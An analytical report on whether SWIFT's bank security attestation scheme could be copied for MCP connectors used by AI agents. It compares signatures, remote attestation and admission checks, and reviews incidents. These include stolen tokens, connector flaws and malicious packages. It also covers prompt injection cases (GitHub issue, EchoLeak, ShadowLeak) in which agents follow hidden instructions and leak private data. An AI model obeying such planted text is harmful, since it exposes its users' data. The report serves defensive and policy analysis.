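Payment screening could have had a similar effect. In 2019 SWIFT found that most of the false orders followed a "corridor", a sequence of sending, receiving and final bank, that the victim had not used in the previous two years. SWIFT's screening service lets a bank require extra confirmation for payments along unfamiliar corridors. A simpler check, comparing the bank's SWIFT messages with its own accounting records each day, also catches many thefts, because thieves usually typed their orders directly into the SWIFT interface and left no matching entry in the accounting system. Brett Lancaster, SWIFT's head of customer security, singled out the screening service, the daily reports and a facility for recalling payments as having made a difference, according to FF News. All three are SWIFT products, so Lancaster had a reason to praise them.

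Screening has been part of the scheme since the 2022 version of the controls. Buchholz explains that banks had until the end of that year to introduce a way to spot abnormal payments, such as those with unusual hours, recipients or currencies, and that this had previously been voluntary. Any benefit of screening since then is partly due to the attestation duty, whereas in 2021 it was not, at least for banks that had introduced screening of their own accord. SWIFT's newer AI-based fraud detection came too late to affect fraud in these years. According to SWIFT's *Annual review 2024*, it began as a pilot in early 2024, and the screening service that contains it has gained more than 1,000 customers since December of that year.

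Thieves may also have moved on to easier targets, such as cryptocurrency exchanges. Bank fraud would then have fallen even if no bank had improved its security. This would fit their behaviour, since they had already changed the amounts, hours and currencies they used by early 2019. But neither SWIFT's 2019 report nor the overseers' accounts of the programme for 2022 and 2023 examine this possibility. Testing it would require following the same groups of thieves over time to see whether their attempts on banks fell as their attempts on exchanges rose.

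Under-reporting could account for some of the missing incidents. According to Dhavase, SWIFT requires its customers to share information after a breach, but a bank can't report what it hasn't noticed, and only two in five of the banks in Eastnets' survey were very confident that they had detected every attempt. A year with no reported cases among more than 11,600 users is surprising, because the overseers saw cyberattacks on the financial sector continuing. Successful thefts are much harder to overlook. Ten fraudulent orders at the sizes SWIFT saw in 2018 and 2019 would total between $2.5 million and $20 million, and the banks that passed on the money would also have records. It is therefore more plausible that banks missed or kept quiet about failed intrusions than that they hid a series of large losses.

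The best evidence would come from comparing users who had the controls with users who didn't. If the controls had stopped the fraud, users without them should have kept reporting incidents for longer. But the count of zero covers all users, including the 3,300 or so who had not declared full compliance in 2023. This suggests that something besides the controls also reduced fraud, perhaps shared intelligence or a change in what thieves were after. The comparison is rough, because many of these users may have lacked only one control, and others only receive messages and are useless to a thief. SWIFT could make a better comparison because it knows which controls each user declared and which users reported intrusions. It could check whether the two were related from 2018 to 2020, when there were still incidents.

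### Who used the attestations

Attestations can also reduce fraud if the banks that read them put pressure on those that fall short, as some large banks did. In SWIFT's collection of interviews, a manager at Lloyds Bank says the bank takes on new counterparties only if they meet all the mandatory controls. Bank of America treats a refusal to share an attestation as a factor in deciding whether to expand business with a client. Banks were more lenient with existing partners. A director at Deutsche Bank wanted to avoid having to "pull the plug", and a risk manager at Standard Bank pointed out that some countries have only one bank to work with.

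At first, many counterparties did not answer requests for their attestations. SWIFT largely solved this in November 2020 with a setting that automatically grants requests from existing partners. Dazard and colleagues report that requests rose by more than 45% in 2021, and that 28% came from institutions that had never sent one before. Pressure from counterparties was therefore growing just as the incidents stopped, but it was still new to many banks.

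The National Bank of Belgium expressed the same disappointment with supervisors' use of the attestation data in its reports on 2022 and 2023. Supervisors have legal power over the users, but they probably contributed less to whatever the scheme had achieved by then than SWIFT's deadlines and other banks did.

### The argument for copying the scheme

Dhavase concludes that governments and industry forums can replicate SWIFT's programme to achieve similar results. For the connectors of AI agents, the argument rests on five premises:

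1. Much of the harm enters through participants with weak security.
2. A short list of controls would stop much of it.
3. Attestations are mostly true, or checking makes them so.
4. Requiring attestations reduces breaches.
5. Somebody can make them a condition of connecting.

SWIFT's experience supports premises 1 and 2 quite well for banks. The thieves in Dhaka and in the 2018 and 2019 cases got in through the victims' own computers, and controls such as a secure zone or a second factor at log-in would have obstructed the steps they took. Connectors may be different, since the stranger who obtained customer records from the online shop's assistant by email did not break into any system.

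SWIFT's figures support premise 3 only indirectly, by showing that declared compliance held up once assessments became compulsory. Even if the first three premises are true, premise 4 needs its own evidence, because participants might attest truthfully to controls they would have had anyway, and attackers might switch to a route the controls don't cover. The fall in reported fraud at SWIFT is consistent with premise 4, but intelligence sharing and screening could have produced much of it.

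Premise 5 was easy to satisfy in banking because SWIFT runs the network and can keep a new user off it until that user has attested. MCP is an open protocol, and anyone can publish a connector without asking the protocol's maintainers. If nobody can make attestation a condition of connecting, the participants with the weakest security can stay out of the scheme.

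## What an attestation shows, and what signatures and hardware proofs show

A SWIFT attestation is a statement about an organisation. Several proposals for protecting connectors also use the word "attestation", but most of them mean a cryptographic check on a piece of software. Such a check is stronger than a declaration in one respect, because a computer can repeat it in milliseconds without relying on anyone's word. But it covers less, because a valid signature shows who released a connector and that nobody has altered it since, not whether the publisher protects its servers or whether the code is malicious.

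### Five kinds of assurance

Before installing the inbox connector, the online shop could look for any of five kinds of assurance, each of which people sometimes call "attestation" or "verification".

| Kind | Who gives it | What it covers | At what moment | What can be wrong although the check passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The participant | Its own security controls | The day it submits the statement | The participant may be mistaken or lying, or may have dropped a control since |
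| Independent assessment | Someone who does not run the controls | The same controls | The time of the assessment | The assessor may have missed a gap, or the participant may have changed something since |
| Directory review | The directory keeper | One connector | Usually before listing | The connector may hide what it does, or may have changed since |
| Signature | Whoever holds the publisher's key | An exact piece of code or tool definition | The moment of signing | The code may be harmful, or a thief may hold the key |
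| Remote attestation | A processor, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for | The code on one machine | The moment of measurement | The code may be harmful, or an attacker may have extracted the key |

Self-attestations and independent assessments can cover things that nobody could discover by inspecting the connector. A publisher might declare that employees must log in with a second factor to release a new version, and an assessor could check this against the release system's settings and recent release records. But these statements can become outdated. A publisher that attests in July can switch off the second factor in August, and its counterparties will still see the July statement.

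A directory review covers one product. The keeper might read the tool definitions, scan the code and try out the tools. If the connector runs on the publisher's servers, the keeper usually has to judge it from outside. Shen and colleagues list several ways a connector can change after passing a review. The publisher may replace harmless tool descriptions with poisoned ones, add a backdoor or redirect calls to another server. A library the connector depends on may also become malicious. Some of these changes may be too small to attract attention on their own. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) traces the problem to MCP, which does not tie a tool description to a fixed version.

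### Signatures and pinned definitions

To sign a file, a publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Hosts can also pin a key or hash, which means storing the one they accepted and reacting if they later receive a different one.

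Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes both for MCP. The task force develops internet standards, but anyone can submit a draft, and it has not adopted this one. Sharif issued a revised version in August. A tool definition would go through these steps:

1. The publisher puts the tool's name, description, parameters and web address into a standard format, so that every computer produces the same bytes.
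2. It computes the hash and signs the text.
3. The host checks the signature, and checks that the connector offering the tool is at the address in the signed text.
4. The host stores the hash when it first sees the tool. If the hash is different on a later connection, the host warns the user, refuses the tool or accepts the change, depending on its settings.

The signed text includes the description because attackers usually hide instructions for the model there. Pinning would therefore reveal a change to the description of `read_ticket` after the shop had approved it, whether the publisher or an intruder on its servers made the change. Pinning would not help if the description was already poisoned when the shop approved it, since the host would pin the poisoned version. Sharif's draft warns hosts not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe, because a malicious publisher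 can sign its own poisoned definitions.

The draft also gives each participant a credential, which it calls a passport, and ranks the credentials by who issued them:

- **L0:** The participant signed its own credential, or uses none.
- **L1:** Some outside authority signed it.
- **L2:** An authority that the host trusts signed it.
- **L3:** That authority has also confirmed that the participant controls its web address, and every tool definition has a valid signature.
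- **L4:** The authority has also carried out a security audit, and the host checks that it hasn't withdrawn the credential.

A self-signed credential stays at L0 whatever level its holder claims, so the draft gives no weight to self-attestation. L4 comes closest to SWIFT's independent assessment. But the draft requires only that the authority have an audit process, and doesn't list the controls an auditor must check. Any organisation may run an authority, so two L4 credentials could rest on very different audits. In the March version of the draft, the two sides agree on a level during MCP's opening handshake, but the protocol's July revision removed that handshake.

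Connector publishers don't yet sign their packages in a uniform way. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, told the US standards agency NIST that signing procedures for MCP packages are at best specific to one platform, and that some package managers require no signature at all. Companies can buy or build some protection themselves. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, for example, specifies message signing and a scan for tools that change after approval.

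A pinned definition can also stay the same while the tool behind it changes. In an experiment reported in *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent the same calls to 16 MCP servers ten times between day 22 and day 77 after a first measurement. Seven tools behaved differently from the first time, although no server's recorded version number had changed. Different behaviour is not necessarily a sign of an attack, and one of the seven tools reported current conditions, which are expected to change. But a host that checked only version numbers would have missed all seven changes. In a separate test, the researchers swapped in a tool that returned corrupted results, and a check on the tool's behaviour reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

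### An admission check before the first call

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a check that a host makes before it uses a connector. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail connector without giving the model every tool Google offered, which might one day include one that deletes all messages.

In this design, the connector publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. The document contains the connector's identity, publisher and version, the name of the signing key, and a clearance level, which is the most sensitive kind of data the connector may handle. Metere calls it a server attestation document, but it contains no statement about a baseline of controls.

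Suppose the shop classes its customer records as "confidential". Before its assistant makes the first call to the inbox connector, the host checks in this order that:

1. the document is readable and describes an MCP server;
2. it has a signature and names a key;
3. the key is on the host's own list of trusted keys and has not expired;
4. the host lets the owner of that key vouch for the stated clearance level;
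5. the signature matches the contents;
6. the clearance level is "confidential" or higher;
7. the connector is at one of the web addresses in the document, if the document names any.

In strict mode the host refuses the connector at the first failure, and in permissive mode it warns the user. The host records its decision in a tamper-evident log.

Approving a connector doesn't approve all its tools. The host keeps a list of allowed tools for each connector, and the shop might put only `read_ticket` and `send_reply` on it. If an attacker's email causes the model to request `delete_ticket`, the host blocks the call before sending anything over the network. The list limits the damage from prompt injection even when the connector isn't malicious. It would not have protected the records that the stranger obtained by email, because that attack used only tools the shop needs every day.

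Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected every one. This is expected, because the host compares names exactly and the model did not have a trusted key. The tests show that the software enforces its rules, and they also exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which failed to tie a valid document to the connector's address. They were not designed to show whether an approved connector is safe, and Metere says the design does not stop one from misbehaving within its permitted tools.

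The value of a clearance depends on what the key's owner examined before signing, which the format does not specify. An optional field can contain a word such as "tested". Individual documents have no expiry date, so a clearance can remain valid until the signing key expires. Google publishes no such document for Gmail, so Enclawed relied on its own signed extension for that connector. This means the connector's user approved it, not its publisher.

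### Certificates for what a connector may do

Maloyan and Namiot's *Breaking the Protocol* proposes an MCP extension called AttestMCP and measures its effect on attacks. Under MCP, a connector declares its own capabilities, such as offering tools or sending prompts to the host's model, and the host can't check the declaration against any outside source. With AttestMCP, an authority signs a certificate that names the connector and the capabilities it may use. Host makers could act as the authorities and recognise one another's certificates.

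To get a certificate, a company proves that it controls its web domain, and an open-source developer proves control of an account at a package registry. Neither has to show that their servers are secure. The "capability attestation" in this proposal therefore checks identity and permissions.

The extension has other parts as well. It authenticates every message, labels prompts that come from a connector so that the host can tell them from the user's, and asks the user before data from one connector goes to another. With all the parts in place, far fewer attacks succeeded:

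| Type of attack | Success with ordinary MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved data | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One connector used against another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompts sent by a connector | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 52.8% | 12.4% |

These numbers are weak evidence that certificates reduce attacks, because the researchers report only the combined effect of AttestMCP's protections. Attacks from one connector on another fell the most, and the obvious cause is the control on data passing between connectors. Even that reduction may be overstated. The reported 8.7% success rate matches the rate for blocking such transfers completely, but AttestMCP by default only asks the user whether to allow them, and 31.7% of attacks succeeded in the earlier test when the user was asked. The researchers also assumed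 that users read each request carefully.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded used instructions in content that a connector had properly retrieved, like the stranger's email to the shop. Maloyan and Namiot consider this a limit of language models that no change to the protocol can remove. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) compared 12 defences, including MCPS, with a list of 23 ways to attack agents that use MCP. No defence covered more than 34% of the list, which also suggests that no single mechanism is enough. This is a count of attack types on paper and does not account for how common or harmful each type is.

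### What hardware can prove

The shop can use remote attestation to check whether the publisher's server is running the connector's signed code, which it can't learn from the signature alone. Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as an isolated environment that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only for computation. The isolation is meant to hold even if an attacker controls the operating system.

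*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how a remote party can check which software is running in a machine's protected area. The machine computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software it loaded there. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The remote party checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If the two match, it knows which software is running, but not whether that software is harmless. For that, someone must have audited the source code, and others must be able to rebuild the program from it and get the same hash.

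MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, separates evidence about the hardware and its firmware, the stored software, and what the software does while it runs. A connector can start with the right software and still go wrong later, for instance if an attacker exploits a flaw in it.

A check made only at connection can't show that the software is still unaltered when a call runs an hour later. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which the connector's side verifies a recent measurement immediately before it runs each call. Most of the system was simulated, including the hardware measurements. In one experiment, simulated attacks altered the software between the check and the call. The design blocked every attack when it accepted measurements up to 50 milliseconds old, 60% when the limit was 500 milliseconds, and none when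 it was five seconds. The exact values depend on the timing of the simulated attacks.

Rules about permitted tools, parameters and order also helped, even without remote attestation. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues tried six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool or taking steps in the wrong order. The full design blocked all six, a simpler version with these rules but no remote attestation blocked five, and a measurement taken only at connection blocked none. None of these versions was meant to stop prompt injection.

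Confidential MCP, which Siddique describes, applies remote attestation to a gateway between the agent and its connectors. It works as follows:

1. The operator writes a policy on which tool calls to allow and loads it into the gateway, which runs inside the protected area.
2. The hardware includes a hash of the policy in its signed measurement, so an outsider can check that the gateway uses the approved rules.
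3. The agent sends every tool call to the gateway, which allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
4. The gateway adds each decision to a record. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the documentation of the open-source version, explains that the gateway signs this record with a key that never leaves the protected area. It produces one record per session or, if the operator prefers, one per call.
5. An auditor or counterparty checks the record against the chip maker's keys, without having to trust the operator.

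A counterparty can thus see what the gateway decided even if the operator wants to hide it. Siddique also states the limits. The record does not prove that the policy was good. So far it covers only the gateway, so it does not show what the connector on the other side does with the data it receives. Attackers may learn secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to steal the signing key, as the TEE.fail attack did on fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The software was still a developer preview in July 2026, and it can run without the special hardware, in which case there is no hardware guarantee.

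With such a gateway, the shop would have had an accurate record of the theft, which would have helped it find out whose data the stranger had received. But every call was within the rules, so to prevent the theft, the shop would have had to write a rule against sending one customer's data to another.

### A signed tool that also leaks data

Signatures and remote attestation are least useful when the harmful code is part of the genuine release. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built validly signed tools that did their advertised job and also leaked data. When the host checked only the signature and the pinned key, the tools leaked data in 108 of 153 attack runs.

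The researchers then tested a common safeguard, an allow-list of the hosts that a tool may contact, on another 91 variants. It stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's host but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. A tool restricted by an allow-list can therefore still send a permitted host data that the host has no right to see.

The most effective defence limited what the tool could see. For each call, the researchers ran temporary copies of the tool and gave each copy only the data that its destination was entitled to receive. They detected no leak in 153 attack runs. When they started the tool afresh for every call but did not separate the data by destination, 15 of the 153 runs leaked data. The defence depends on the deploying organisation labelling its data correctly, and it does not cover prompt injection without hidden code, which needs other measures. Aun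 and colleagues created the attacks themselves, so the results can't show how common such tools are.

Suppose the shop installs a connector that translates tickets well but also leaks customers' details. The signature is valid, because the publisher signed the hidden code along with the rest. Remote attestation succeeds too, because the server is running exactly the software the publisher released.

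A directory review might find the problem. Aun and colleagues tried two quick checks on 52 signed releases with hidden code. An automated scan flagged only one after the researchers had disguised the code, and a short test with three calls flagged 28. A longer review might catch more, but the directory keeper would have to repeat it for every update.

Whether an attestation would help depends on how the hidden code got into the release. If an attacker used an employee's stolen password, a second factor at log-in might have kept the attacker out. If the code came from a compromised library, the publisher might have found it by reviewing its dependencies. In both cases, a true statement about these controls would have been useful to the shop. But if the publisher itself wanted the data, it could meet every control on the list and still steal it. An assessor who examines log-ins and updates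 might well miss a few hidden lines of code.

SWIFT's scheme protects honest members against intruders but does little against a dishonest bank. This matters less in banking, where supervisors watch most members. But anyone can publish a connector, so an attestation scheme for connectors would need some other protection against dishonest publishers, such as product reviews or limits on the data each tool receives.

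### Which of the five could support a SWIFT-like scheme

Of the five kinds of assurance, only self-attestation and independent assessment can show a counterparty how an organisation protects its systems, as SWIFT's scheme does. They can also cover participants that checks on a connector would miss, such as the shop that lets its assistant read the whole customer database. Checking the connector's code would not reveal that decision, but the shop could attest that it limits such access, and an assessor could inspect its settings.

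Directory reviews, signatures and remote attestation concern products and machines, so they can't replace a statement about an organisation. They could, however, make parts of that statement unnecessary or easier to check. If a baseline required publishers to sign their releases, hosts could verify the signatures instead of relying on a yearly declaration. A company could use remote attestation to show that its gateway ran an approved policy, and leave an assessor to judge whether the policy was sensible. A directory keeper could attest that it reviews connectors again after each update, which would give users some idea of how old a review might be.

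Assessors could also use the technical proposals to deliver their results. An assessor could examine a publisher's controls and then sign a document like Metere's, and hosts could refuse any connector that lacked one. This would resemble SWIFT's rule for new users, except that a host could check for the document before every call. Each document would need an expiry date, and assessors would have to agree on a list of controls, but Metere's proposal provides neither.

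## Which attacks on connectors come through a participant's weak security?

Premise 1 of the argument for copying SWIFT's scheme is that much of the harm enters through participants with weak security. Requiring attestation can improve only a participant's own controls, so the premise depends on whether better controls at some participant would have stopped the attacks seen so far. Attackers have stolen access tokens from a company that stored them, exploited flaws in connector software, published malicious connectors, and placed hostile text where even a secure connector would deliver it to a model. An attacker has to break into somebody's systems to steal tokens but may need only an email address to send hostile text.

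### Tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies place on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies can link it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many of them keep their customer records. Drift stored access tokens for these links, so anyone who obtained the tokens could read a company's data without attacking the company itself.

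Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate. From March to June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and looked for secrets such as passwords and keys, then entered Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. In September, The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that nobody yet knew how the intruder had got into the GitHub account.

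*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, including support cases and user details, from 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder searched this data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open further systems, and on 9 August also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts linked to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from AppExchange, its directory of add-ons. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. When the September report appeared, 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them.

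The theft closely resembles the one from Bangladesh Bank. In both cases the intruder spent months inside one participant's network, moved from an ordinary system to a critical one, and then sent requests with genuine credentials. The platform in the middle had no flaw of its own, a point Larsen and colleagues stress about Salesforce and SWIFT's chief executive stressed about SWIFT. The receiving side might also have noticed something odd, because Drift's real traffic came from a known set of addresses, while some of the thief's came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts.

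Salesloft had more outside assurance than most connector publishers. According to Salesloft's *Security & Compliance*, an audit firm tests the controls of both Salesloft and Drift every year for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which software companies commonly show to customers. Auditors also re-certify Salesloft's security management every year against the international standard ISO 27001. Because the page describes current practice, it doesn't prove that a valid report covered Drift in March 2025, though yearly audits make it likely. Drift had also published a self-assessment, which Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Drift* (2019) shows was last renewed on 8 March 2022, three years before the intruder arrived. The registry now marks the self-assessment as deprecated because Drift did not update it in time, but notes that this doesn't necessarily mean non-compliance.

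After the theft, Salesloft and Mandiant ended access to the GitHub account through personal access tokens and outside collaborators, replaced secrets they found in the code and tightened log-ins for privileged users. These are ordinary controls that a baseline could include. The case therefore supports premise 1, but it also gives reason to doubt that audits find the weaknesses thieves use.

### Flaws in connector software

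In July 2025 the software security company JFrog disclosed a serious flaw in mcp-remote, which security databases list as CVE-2025-6514. Some hosts could then use only connectors running on the user's own computer, and mcp-remote let them reach connectors elsewhere. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains the attack:

1. The user adds the address of a remote connector to the host's settings, and the host starts mcp-remote.
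2. The connector asks mcp-remote to log in, and mcp-remote asks where the log-in page is.
3. A malicious connector replies with text that contains a command in place of a normal web address.
4. mcp-remote tries to open this "address" in a browser. On Windows it does so through PowerShell, a program that runs commands, and PowerShell runs the attacker's.

This let the attacker run any command on a Windows machine. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over what they did. The attack worked only if the user connected to a malicious or hijacked connector, or used an unencrypted connection on a network where the attacker could alter the traffic. Glen Maddern, the main maintainer, quickly released a fix.

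Users had downloaded mcp-remote more than 437,000 times by then, according to BeyondMachines, a security news service. Shen and colleagues write that the flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments, but they seem to count every download as a separate machine. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the official record, rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on the day of publication. There are no known victims or data losses. Guides by Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face covered the tool, which may have reassured users, although appearing in a guide doesn't mean that a tool has had a security review.

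Better-staffed projects have similar flaws. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one in the official Python library for building MCP software. A malicious server could redirect the exchange in which a host obtains its access token, and steal the credentials. The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

In October 2026 an attacker caused damage by exploiting a flaw in a connector run by Mittwald, a German web-hosting company. The connector was an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their websites. David (2026) summarises the company's account in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then spent the next days registering test accounts and behaving much like an ordinary user. On 27 October they registered another account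 and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the MCP server off.

By then the attacker had read the session tokens of customers who used the connector and compromised 56 customer projects. A service issues a session token after a user logs in, so someone who steals the token needs neither the password nor the second factor. Each token gave access to every project the customer could open. Mittwald has found no customer data published online, but it treats all data from 27 October onward as compromised. It is unclear whether anyone independent had reviewed the connector before its launch.

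Like the thieves in Dhaka, this attacker broke into one participant's systems and stole working credentials that others would trust. Mittwald could have prevented this, for example by finding the flaw before launch or by keeping the tokens where the connector could not expose them. Customers could do little except avoid the connector.

Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install abandoned MCP servers because the servers appear in the agents' training data. Nobody is left to patch the serious flaws in these servers or attest to their security, so only the host maker or the deploying organisation can keep them out.

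### Malicious connectors

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In 2025 someone copied the code of its official MCP server from GitHub and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The first fifteen versions worked as expected. According to *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, from the Thai government's computer emergency team (ThaiCERT), version 1.0.16 followed on 17 September 2025. Its one new line of code blind-copied the publisher on every email the agent sent.

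Koi, the security company that discovered the change, says the copied emails could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents. It estimates that about 300 organisations used the package and sent between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day through it. This is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth were in active use. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643, which would include the harmless versions if the count goes back to the first release. The publisher could therefore have received mail from far fewer than 300 organisations.

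The publisher used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of genuine projects. When Koi contacted the publisher, the publisher didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. Removing a package from a registry doesn't affect installed copies, so those kept sending the emails.

Nobody had broken into Postmark, which says it had no part in the postmark-mcp package and had never published its MCP server on npm. Even if Postmark had truthfully attested to excellent security, the emails would still have gone to the impostor. No one has reported that the impostor held a certificate, and npm lets people publish packages without a security review. The most obvious weak point was the procedures of the organisations that installed postmark-mcp, since they could have checked whether Postmark offered it.

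A similar operation was active in late 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarises findings by the security company Apiiro about two fake connectors for cryptocurrency exchanges. The connectors download one program that steals data and another that replaces cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard so that victims pay the thief. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the connectors do this before the agent's first tool call, so a host that asks the user to approve every call gives no protection. The operation had 36 live repositories. Its 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February, but some of that may have come from victims who never used the connectors. The number of organisations or people affected is unknown.

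Attackers can also put malicious code into a genuine product. In October 2026, an altered version of the official Claude Code extension appeared on the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, so this was host software and not a connector, but users install both in much the same way. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension gave an outsider a key for logging in to the user's computer and sent out details about it, until version 2.1.314 replaced the extension. Users could not have caught this by checking the name and publisher, as they could have with postmark-mcp. The attacker must have got past either the publisher's or the marketplace's controls, so the case fits premise 1 better than the impostors do.

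### Hostile text in a sound connector

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs used GitHub's own MCP server to steal private data from a demonstration account (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). The account had a public repository with a computer game and several private repositories with personal information. Anyone on GitHub can file an "issue", usually a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one with instructions for the agent to collect information about the game's author from their other repositories and add it to the game's public page.

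They then asked Claude Desktop, running the Claude 4 Opus model, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a publicly readable pull request (a proposed change to the code). The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

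The server's code had no flaw. GitHub delivered a real issue to an authorised user, and then accepted a pull request from the same user. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub alone cannot solve the problem by changing its server. Any security certificate that GitHub held would have been accurate but would not have prevented the attack. GitHub (2025) later added a check for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories, which would protect those secrets but not other private data, such as a salary. Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one connector supplies all three parts of the "lethal trifecta", so the user did not have to combine it with another.

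No organisation lost data in the demonstration. Shen and colleagues describe what appears to be this demonstration as a real attack by criminals, which overstates the evidence. Invariant Labs sells software that detects such attacks, but it published the planted issue and the agent's full log, so readers can check what happened.

Researchers found a comparable weakness, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker sent someone at the company an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email, it also fetched other internal data and encoded it in a web request that the attacker could see, without anyone having to click on anything. Microsoft rated the problem's severity 9.3 out of 10, while its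 score in the US vulnerability database was 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no customer whose data an attacker had taken this way.

ShadowLeak, also from 2025, began with an email to a Gmail account that the user had connected to ChatGPT's research agent. Instructions in the email, hidden from the user, made the agent find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address, and visit it. The request came from the servers that ran the agent, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might never have seen it. The developers fixed the problem about two months after learning of it, and there was no evidence of victims.

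Hostile text can also come from a participant. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud provider sent AI agents prompts that requested local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse of its services and said it would stop. The company sent the prompts by choice, not because of a break-in, so a declaration about its log-ins or its network would not have covered them.

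### Who could have prevented each kind of attack

| Kind of attack | Cases | Who could have prevented it | Likeness to the Bangladesh Bank theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen tokens | Salesloft Drift | The company that stored the tokens | Close: an intruder broke into a participant and used genuine credentials |
| Flaw in connector software | Mittwald, mcp-remote | The publisher; after a fix, also the deploying organisation | Close at Mittwald; looser for mcp-remote, where the attacker would run a connector and wait for victims |
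| Tampered release | Claude Code extension | The publisher or the directory keeper | Fairly close: an attacker got past a genuine participant's controls |
| Malicious connector | postmark-mcp, fake cryptocurrency connectors | The directory keeper and the deploying organisation | Weak: the attacker joined as a publisher and had no need to break in |
| Hostile text in a sound connector | GitHub demonstration, EchoLeak, ShadowLeak | The host maker and the deploying organisation | Very weak: the attacker needed no access to any participant's systems |

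Shen and colleagues divide responsibility similarly, grouping their 38 threats by the kind of remedy each requires. They make the host responsible for countering prompt injection, which would require it to keep retrieved data separate from instructions. They recommend signatures and other proofs of identity against impostors and altered connectors, and secure coding by the publisher against flaws in a server.

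The Drift theft affected far more organisations than any other case here, if Google's count of potential victims is even roughly right. Together, Drift and Mittwald solidly support premise 1 for data theft in general. But neither theft depended on how a language model reads text. Drift's intruder sent ordinary database queries with stolen tokens, which would still have been useful if Drift had been a simple contact form. The two cases therefore illustrate a risk that connectors share with all linked software. The attackers in the prompt injection cases did not exploit any weakness in log-ins, networks or updates.

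The known cases may also be misleading about which attacks are common. Drift's intruder deleted records of the database queries, but Salesforce's logs survived, and companies could use them to find out what had been stolen. A theft like ShadowLeak might leave nothing in the victim's own logs, and a model that has followed hidden instructions may still give the user a normal answer. Researchers have shown that such thefts are possible, and criminals have had access to the published methods for more than a year. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used them.

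### Surveys of public connectors

Several surveys have looked for weak security across many public connectors. The largest, by the security company OX, examined 15,465 MCP servers listed in public indexes. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX found no vetting by the marketplaces. Some servers had web addresses whose registration had expired, so a stranger could register them and answer the hosts that still connect to them. Others ran behind consumer tunnels, which are services that make a private computer reachable from the internet.

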